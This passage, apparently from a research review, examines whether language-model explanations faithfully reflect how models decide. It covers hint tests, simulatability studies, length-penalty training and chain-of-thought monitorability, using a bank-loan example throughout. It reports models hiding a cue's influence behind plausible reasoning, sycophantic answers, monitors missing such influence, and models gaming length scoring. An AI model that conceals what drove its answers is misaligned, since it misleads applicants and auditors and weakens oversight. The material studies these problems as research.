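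The counts are also somewhat uncertain because a language model checked for mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated two of their tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The bank example supports them. The officer's note may have led the model to write about the applicant's income, and that text may have contributed to the refusal. The rationale would then describe a real part of the process. But an applicant who read it would try to earn more, and an auditor would have no reason to look at the note. Still, when an explanation leaves out a hint, researchers shouldn't treat the omission as proof that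 the rest of the explanation is invented.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Another test of an explanation is its simulatability, which is how well it lets an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs. If a model's explanation for declining an applicant is low income, an observer should expect the model to approve a similar applicant with a higher income.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study from February, turned this idea into a score. They argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because capable models rarely fall for the hints. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

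$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{exp}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

where *a*<sub>exp</sub> is the observer's accuracy with the explanation and *a*<sub>no</sub> is the accuracy without it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, it provides 12 of the 40 points that were available, a gain of 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also counts as 30%. A score of 100% means that the explanation makes prediction perfect, and a negative score means that it misleads the observer.

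The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs, income and moral dilemmas. For most datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two facts. The model answered the first case and explained its answer, either before or after giving it. Five other language models, the observers, saw both cases and the model's answer to the first, then predicted its answer to the second case with and without the explanation.

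| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive score. The smallest did worst, but larger models had no clear advantage above a modest size. Longer explanations weren't better either. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users averaged 135 words and helped the observers more than the full chains of thought, which averaged 722. The observers may have struggled to find the relevant parts of the longer text.

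Even with explanations, the observers were wrong about a fifth of the time. Some errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same case. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who knew the model's most common answer to every case would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

The gain also varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

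Mayne and colleagues classify an explanation as highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they list. The count includes cases the observers might have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't show how often the explanations caused the mistakes. In the income task, highly misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation did. So the explanations in that task didn't seem to hide bias in particular.

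Explanations helped partly because the observers were prone to predicting changes that didn't happen. Without explanations, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. The two strongest observers made this mistake less often even without explanations, and explanations improved their overall accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

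### Do models know something about themselves?

An explanation could help an observer even if it contains no special knowledge of the model. Income matters in most lending decisions, so an outsider who saw only the application and the refusal might also give income as the reason. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

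| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were more useful than outside explanations by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the outside explanation came from a stronger model. Some models may have benefited from access to their own chains of thought, but the Gemma 3 models don't produce a separate chain of thought and still had an advantage.

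One example shows how another model's explanation can miss the reasons behind a model's answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 cited a combination of low salary, entry-level position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the models gave different answers. All five observers predicted a model's answer in the second case correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

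This is good evidence that models have some knowledge of how they decide. But in the table, outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Different models may rely on similar facts, or any sensible explanation may help the observers. Either way, a high score doesn't mean that most of an explanation's value comes from the model's knowledge of itself.

### Worded attributions and self-written rationales

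A company could also calculate an attribution for a language model's answer and put it into words with a template. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared this method with rationales that models wrote themselves. They gave three small models a Wikipedia passage and a question about it. A program found the most influential sentence and word by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. GPT-5 mini, as the judge, then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage.

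The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template with the top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with the top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
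| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template with the top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted a sentence was more useful than a fluent rationale written after the answer. When GPT-4o mini reworded the attribution, most of the benefit was lost, even though it had instructions to use only the evidence it received. The choice of sentence also mattered. For Llama 3, quoting the most influential sentence added 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random one.

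But these gains may come more from learning about the passage than from learning about the models. The judge's prompt contained both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so a sentence quoted from the passage could give the judge the answer to the second question. In one case, the judge had to predict how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. It first guessed 1890. It then read in the chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. That was enough for it to predict correctly that the model would find the question unanswerable, without knowing anything about how the model worked.

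Hong and Roth tested this by giving the judge one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

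The results also depend on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 judged the Llama 3 explanations, chains of thought still added 17.9 points, but the two templates that quoted a sentence each added only 3.9. The sentence alone no longer beat the sentence plus a word, so that advantage was probably specific to GPT-5 mini. A fairer comparison would let the judge read the passage, as an auditor normally could.

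### People gain less than model judges

Both of these studies used language models as the observers. Hong and Roth (January 2026) also used people as observers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and changed each question in seven ways, for example by replacing a word or adding a fact. Observers then predicted the model's answer to the new version, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

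Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. On average, chains of thought did slightly worse than rationales written after the answer, whereas they had done far better in the June study. The questions in this study came without a passage for the reasoning to reveal, which may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models.

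The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of about 5%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. An explanation helped when it contained a rule that also applied to the new question. But explanations could also mislead, as when one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and assumed that the model would call police work dangerous.

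The model judge and the participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with around 50% by chance. A high simulatability score from a model judge is therefore weak evidence that a person would understand the model better. The score can still show that the explanation contains information that another program could use, even if most readers can't.

### Training a model to explain itself

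A developer can also train a model to give more accurate explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They ran the model with and without the hint. Then, leaving the original model unchanged, they trained a copy to predict whether removing the hint would change the original's answer and what the new answer would be.

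| Model making the prediction | Completely correct |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3 8B | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the same task | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B without this training | 8.9% |

The untrained model reported that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that it changed about half of the answers. The trained copy outperformed Llama, which is further evidence that a model has access to information about itself that an outsider lacks. But the copy could be predicting how it would answer without the hint rather than recalling what influenced the original answer. For a single known hint, a developer doesn't need an explainer, because running the model once more without the hint shows its effect directly. Training would be more valuable if it taught the model to report influences that nobody had thought to test.

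In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to disclose in their reasoning what had influenced their answers. They ran a model on the same question with and without a cue, such as the user's opinion. A second model read the reasoning the first model gave with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to state how the cue had affected it. Hase and Potts then trained the model on the successful versions and against the unsuccessful ones. The training also discouraged the model from claiming that a cue had mattered when it hadn't.

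For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this raised the monitor's detection rate for cue-influenced answers from 12% to 87% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model wasn't simply attributing every answer to the cue. Accuracy on the questions usually fell by only one or two points. Telling a model to explain itself faithfully, or giving it more time to reason, worked much less well.

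The training changes what a model discloses, but doesn't stop it from following the cue. One question was whether a woman was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it. The user thought she wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and called the act minor, without mentioning the user's opinion as an influence. After training, it reasoned that most people would consider the act wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective and answered that she wasn't wrong. In the bank's case, a model trained this way might disclose that it was following the officer's note, and the bank could then decide whether the note should have counted.

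The improvement was much smaller for other influences. For a large Qwen model, a score that reflects both detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% with cues *against* one, such as a fake code comment calling it incorrect. The researchers also trained gpt-oss-120b on more varied changes to the questions, such as asking about a different substance. This typically improved predictions by only about two points, and on two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning text. Training on cues didn't carry over to these more general changes, or vice versa.

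Zaman and Srivastava warn in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* against training models merely to mention artificial hints, and prefer training that encourages them to reveal real-world influences. The poor transfer supports that advice. A bank that trained a model to report when it had followed an officer's opinion would have little reason to expect it to also report the influence of an applicant's postcode, and would have to test for that separately.

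## What is lost when a model is trained to reason in fewer words?

A chain of thought is often much longer than the answer that follows it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ThinkPrune* that a small DeepSeek model used an average of 10,355 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on four sets of maths questions. Generating tokens costs money, so developers train models to reach the same answers with fewer of them.

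Training a model to reason in fewer words may remove the sentence a reader most needs. Suppose the bank's model writes that the applicant's income is low for this loan, that savings might make up for it, and that it will decline because the loan officer advised declining. After training, it might write only that the income is low. The decision is the same and the shorter text is still true, but a reader could no longer tell that the officer's note determined the decision.

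Much of the text may be dispensable, though. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested steps that seemed to come after a model had settled on its answer. Cutting the reasoning off at these steps preserved or improved the final answer more often than cutting it off at comparable steps elsewhere. A length penalty can also change the wording without changing the content. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), a length penalty taught models to prefer the shorter of two equivalent constructions, and the preference carried over to closely related constructions that weren't in the training.

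### Three ways to reward shorter reasoning

Three common methods for shortening a model's reasoning use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the high-scoring attempts. The methods differ in how length affects the score.

ThinkPrune sets a hard token limit. An attempt scores 1 if it reaches the correct answer within the limit and 0 otherwise, so being even shorter earns no extra reward. Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000.

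Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and penalised attempts that missed it in either direction:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,|n_{\text{target}}-n|$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the attempt's length, and α sets the size of the penalty. They used α = 0.0003, so a correct answer more than about 3,333 tokens off target scores worse than a wrong answer of exactly the target length. A second version treats the target as a maximum. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both versions to make a model from the Korean company Naver more practical to deploy.

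The group length penalty, which the developers of the Chinese model Kimi k1.5 introduced in 2025, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{n-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}$$

The shortest attempt in the group gets 0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. For a correct answer, the program multiplies this figure by a chosen weight and adds the result to the score. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short.

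The table shows how the methods would score four correct attempts at one problem. It assumes a ThinkPrune limit of 4,000 tokens, an L1 target of 2,000 and a weight of 1 for the group penalty.

| Length of attempt | ThinkPrune | L1 | Group length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 5,000 tokens | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

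Only the group penalty always gives the shortest correct attempt the highest score. None of the three scores depends on what the reasoning contains, so a sentence stating that the officer's note mattered adds tokens without raising any of the scores.

Models trained with ThinkPrune to reason in fewer words seem to lose little accuracy. After all three stages of training, the small DeepSeek model used 3,574 tokens instead of 10,355, and its average accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. A larger model, QwQ-32B, used about half as many tokens as before, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.4%. In the small model's reasoning, words that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, while words that signal calculation became slightly more common relative to the length of the text. Hou and colleagues also assessed readability by measuring how predictable the text was to another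 model, and found little change.

Those results are reassuring for maths, where a reader mainly needs the calculation. In a loan decision, the informative part may be the hesitation, where the model might weigh the applicant's savings against the officer's advice. A readability check wouldn't show that the hesitation was missing.

A developer can also cut off the model's reasoning at a token limit without retraining it. In one of Hou and colleagues' examples, the original model used 453 of its 2,000 tokens to understand the problem and ran out before it found its mistake. The trained model used 166 tokens for the same stage and got the answer right. A cut-off is also riskier than training for anyone relying on the explanation, because the text may end before the deciding step even though the model still gives an answer.

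### A test on three models

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained the models on about 2,200 competition maths problems and ran L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. This gave five settings per model, or 15 in total.

They measured faithfulness with the simulatability test and the seven decision tasks from Mayne and colleagues. Three other language models acted as observers and read the chain of thought as the explanation. The table gives the normalized gain from the reasoning. Bold figures are significantly lower than before training.

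| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | **29.0%** | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Group length penalty | **23.0%** | 33.1% | **29.7%** |
| L1, 512 tokens | **24.6%** | 30.6% | **21.5%** |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | **24.3%** | **26.4%** | **21.3%** |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | **26.4%** | **25.3%** | **20.3%** |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The largest losses were for Olmo3-7B trained with L1, whose reasoning became about 70% shorter while the gain dropped from 38.4% to around 21%. But when the group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29%, with no real change in the gain.

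For Qwen3-8B, the loosest L1 target did the most harm and the tightest did none, which suggests that lost words were not the main cause.

The Olmo3-7B results under L1 may reflect a bad training run more than the effect of brevity. The model's accuracy on a standard maths test fell from 92% to about 70%, and it barely learned to follow the length target, averaging between 1,231 and 1,422 tokens whichever target it received. However, lost ability can't explain all the results. Under the group penalty, Qwen3-4B did as well on the maths test as before, but its gain on the decision tasks fell by almost ten points.

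### Less predictable answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues traced most of the loss to inconsistency, which limits how well any observer can predict a model's answers. They asked each model every question ten times and calculated the gain of an ideal observer who always guessed the most common answer. Qwen3-4B under the group penalty shows how this works:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
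| Repeated answers that match the most common one | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Highest possible gain | 64.0% | 49.2% |
| Actual gain | 32.7% | 23.0% |

Before training, the reasoning provided about 51% of the maximum gain. If it had still provided 51% after training, the gain would have been about 25.1%. So of the 9.6 points lost, about 7.6 came from the lower maximum and only 2 from less useful reasoning. A small drop in consistency lowers the maximum gain a lot because observers guess about two-thirds of the answers correctly without the reasoning, and the gain counts only the remaining third.

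The lower ceiling accounted for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. For Qwen3-4B under the two tighter L1 targets, it accounted for only about a quarter, so the reasoning itself had become a worse guide.

Across all 15 settings, the change in gain had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in length. Part of the first correlation is expected because consistency limits how large the gain can be, and the settings come from only three models. Still, the comparison suggests that missing text is probably not the main cause of the losses.

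The diabetes task shows how inconsistency affects an explanation. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. An observer who read that reasoning could predict nearly every answer, and the gain was 76.7%.

After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, the model answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients with glucose in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. In its reasoning, the model still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. But an observer who knew only that a patient was prediabetic could now predict the model's answer only about half the time. Consistency on this task fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the gain fell to 11.8%.

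Whether the new reasoning is unfaithful depends on what one expects of it. Glucose still mattered more than chance would suggest, so naming it was at least partly accurate. But a reader would infer a firm rule that the model no longer followed. For a lender, the inconsistency would be a serious fault by itself, because two identical applicants could get different decisions, and no wording of the reasons could justify that.

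Training sometimes made answers more consistent. On predicting the results of a bank's marketing calls, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and the gain rose by around 20 points. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that shortening often made models less safe, more prone to false statements or less reliable across languages, and that the pattern varied with the method. A developer who checks only accuracy and length would miss such changes.

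The reasoning did get worse for one important group of pairs, those where the model gave different answers to the two cases. Even before training, reading the chain of thought made observers 2 to 3 points less accurate on these pairs. After training, they lost a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

One pair of patients differed only in genetic risk. The untrained Olmo3-7B answered no for the patient with low risk and yes for the one with medium risk. In its reasoning about the first patient, the model set genetic risk aside and focused on glucose. All three observers wrongly predicted no for the second patient after reading this reasoning, but correctly predicted yes without it. Such cases matter most to a refused applicant, who wants to know which change would turn a no into a yes.

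### Can a reader still detect an influence?

The bank may have a narrower question, such as whether someone reading the reasoning could tell that the officer's note changed the decision. That question is about monitorability, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a good result on monitorability can't substitute for one on faithfulness, or vice versa. Results from Lewis-Lim and colleagues support this.

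They used a measure that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. Suppose the model declines an application 80% of the time with the officer's note and 40% of the time without it. Then at least half of the refusals with the note must be due to the note:

$$R=\frac{0.80-0.40}{0.80}=0.5$$

A monitor, usually another language model, reads each chain of thought and flags the ones where the note seems to have influenced the answer. If it flags 30% of the refusals, it has found 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the minimum it should find. The researchers then multiply this figure by a factor for false alarms. If the monitor correctly leaves 90% of the chains of thought unflagged both when there is no note and when the model approves the loan despite it, the factor is 0.9 and the score is 0.54. A perfect score is 1.

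The measure is lenient because *R* is only a minimum. The note may have influenced some of the other refusals, and a monitor could miss all of those and still score 1.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran two tests, the first on sycophancy, which means adjusting an answer to suit the user. The model had to help with a decision, and its prompt or a retrieved document revealed the user's views, either directly or through material such as emails. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by summarizing the user's profile and related the answer to it, and admitting that kind of influence can take just one sentence.

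In the second test, 150 medical exam questions included a cue favouring a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it was correct. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. L1 with the 512-token target lowered scores by more than 0.2 on all three models, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

The drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how long the reasoning was afterward. Under the tightest target, Olmo3-7B still wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under ThinkPrune, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A fixed minimum length would therefore be a poor safeguard.

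After training, the cue's influence was harder to see in the model's reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. In one question, a teenager developed rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery. The correct treatment was dantrolene, but the cue claimed that doctors most often chose cyproheptadine. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine, but the original gave the cue as its reason, while the trained version gave a medical argument instead.

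Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. The monitor was instructed to count them as undisclosed influence, which seems right, although a doctor reading the text would at least see that the prompt included colleagues' opinions.

A model can also get a good monitorability score when the influence is large. After training with the group penalty, the claim about what doctors most often chose raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the cued answer by 39 percentage points, up from 25 before training. A bank could end up with a model that discloses the officer's influence about as often as before but follows the officer more.

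### Other evidence on length

Earlier work gave more reason for concern. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing word count, though some of their models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring by reasoning in Chinese.

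These findings conflict less than they seem to. Heavy compression reduced monitorability in the medical test, which agrees with Kaufmann and colleagues' prediction. Longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, but there are exceptions. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts blocks of text at once instead of one token at a time, reasons more briefly than the corresponding Gemma model but is about as easy to monitor.

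The training material may matter as well. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained on maths problems, which contain no officer's note for the model to leave out. If a bank applied a length penalty while training on its own loan decisions, it would directly reward the model for dropping the note from its reasoning, so the mild results may not carry over.

The original reasoning was incomplete too. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied difficult diagnoses that models almost never got right without reasoning first. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the reasoning almost never disclosed this. They suggest that a model may need written steps for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, and then use another fact without mentioning it. A lender would have the same problem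 if an applicant's sex affected a decision in this way. Longer reasoning wouldn't necessarily reveal the influence, so if a shorter version omits it, the shortening may not be the cause.

### Asking for brevity

A bank that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can ask for brief reasoning in the prompt. Direct tests of how this affects faithfulness are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from prompts that ask for more reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge the sentiment of short texts and explain why each step was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps that the answer depended on hardly changed, at 15.4% compared with 14.1%. Another prompt, which asked for the key indicators one by one, raised that share from 11.9% to 20.6% but lowered accuracy from 95%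 to 76%.

Mayne and colleagues also found that setting models to reason harder improved simulatability only to a limited extent. This suggests that asking for less reasoning may lose little, but it doesn't prove it, because a prompt for brevity could remove the one useful sentence even if a prompt for detail adds only useless ones. The bank can check by running the same applications with and without the officer's note, under both the brief and the ordinary prompt, and comparing how often the reasoning discloses the note.

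### Summaries of hidden reasoning

Often the bank can't read the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the reasoning itself. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hidden reasoning of leading providers' models is more detailed than the summaries.

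Summarizing the reasoning creates another chance to omit the influence that decided the answer. The sycophancy results were good because the short reasoning still included a sentence about the user's views, and the monitor read the full text. A summary of the main arguments for a refusal could omit a single sentence about the officer's note and still describe everything else fairly.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. This method could be adapted to check summaries, but a summary that omitted the note could score well on both. Low income is easy to understand and is enough for a reader to predict a refusal, even if the model would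 have approved the loan without the officer's advice.

Alternatively, the bank could ask the model to reason in its visible answer. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared hidden and visible reasoning in six models and found systematic differences in features such as checking and backtracking. For some models, one or two features could distinguish the two kinds of reasoning with over 90% accuracy. Because they differ, the bank would have to test separately whether the model discloses the officer's influence in its visible reasoning.

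## Would anyone notice an unfaithful explanation?

An applicant who gets a refusal letter can check its reasons against what they know about themselves, so someone who has never been bankrupt will notice if the letter mentions a bankruptcy. But this catches only mistakes in the lender's data. If the letter cites recent inquiries and the applicant did apply for three credit cards last year, the reason looks right even if the model didn't use the inquiries. The applicant would have to sense that the explanation itself was wrong, and experiments suggest that people are bad at this.

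### Reasons that contain no information

The best-known experiment on empty reasons is reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

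| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was big. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the familiar form of a request with a reason, and ignore what the reason says, until the effort involved makes them think. If that is right, we would expect applicants to read a loan refusal fairly carefully, because a loan matters more than a short wait.

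The groups were very small, though, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that the empty reason raised agreement to small favours by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. Across both sizes of favour, it raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points. He considers the data too noisy to support the confident claims popular books make about them.

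For *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, Folkes ran three more copying-machine studies with different wording and did not reproduce the result. In one, people were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one most readers remember.

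Langer and colleagues also tested letters, the form a refusal notice takes. They posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and 40 other people from the Manhattan phone book. Doctors returned it 55% of the time if the cover letter took a form the researchers considered usual, such as a signed request, and 32% of the time if it didn't. The other recipients returned it less often with the usual form (20%) than without it (37%). The researchers suggested that these people were used to different kinds of letters, which may be true, but they proposed this only after seeing the results.

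In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had thirty people use a mock diet app to plan meals for a fictional person. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones that described what the app supposedly calculated and how certain it was.

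| Number of people out of 10 | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad for lunch | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations produced almost as much trust as the real ones, and slightly more people felt they understood. But the explanation for the salad wasn't completely empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people who followed it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise. With ten people per group, a split of 0 and 4 would also occur about 9% of the time by chance. Eiband and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, and everyone in it had a background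 in IT. They sensibly suggest that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones, as well as with none. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether the content of an explanation had any effect.

### Explanations that are wrong

A wrong reason can be harder to notice than an empty one because it can look normal. In Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), *Why Would You Suggest That?*, 99 people rated headlines that a language model had suggested for news stories. Some suggestions came with a deliberately false account of how the model had chosen the headline. When people rated each response separately, they trusted these about as much as the others. When they ranked several responses side by side, they put those with false accounts lower. A loan applicant receives only one letter, so they can't make that comparison.

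Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how wrong an explanation was. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted the stretch that supposedly determined the AI's answer. The highlighting was correct for one group, but for three others the researchers shifted it so that it only partly covered the right stretch. After 20 practice rounds that each revealed the AI's answer, participants predicted its answers for 20 more graphs. Guessing would have been right half the time.

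| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 55% overlap, participants did little better than guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the highlighting was correct. Their sense of understanding fell much less than their ability to predict. They had also learned the right answer after every practice round, which is far more help than a refused applicant gets. Hong and Roth's participants, who read GPT-4's explanations of its own answers, similarly gained much more confidence than accuracy.

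The difference between 85% and 100% overlap was too uncertain to interpret, so the study doesn't show that every error matters. Even with correct highlighting, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Some people evidently can't use a faithful explanation, so they would be unlikely to notice an unfaithful one.

A loan officer who reviews a model's decisions has the slightly different task of using the explanation to catch wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult science and maths problems that participants mostly couldn't solve themselves. Participants were split into five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's reported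 precision and recall.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
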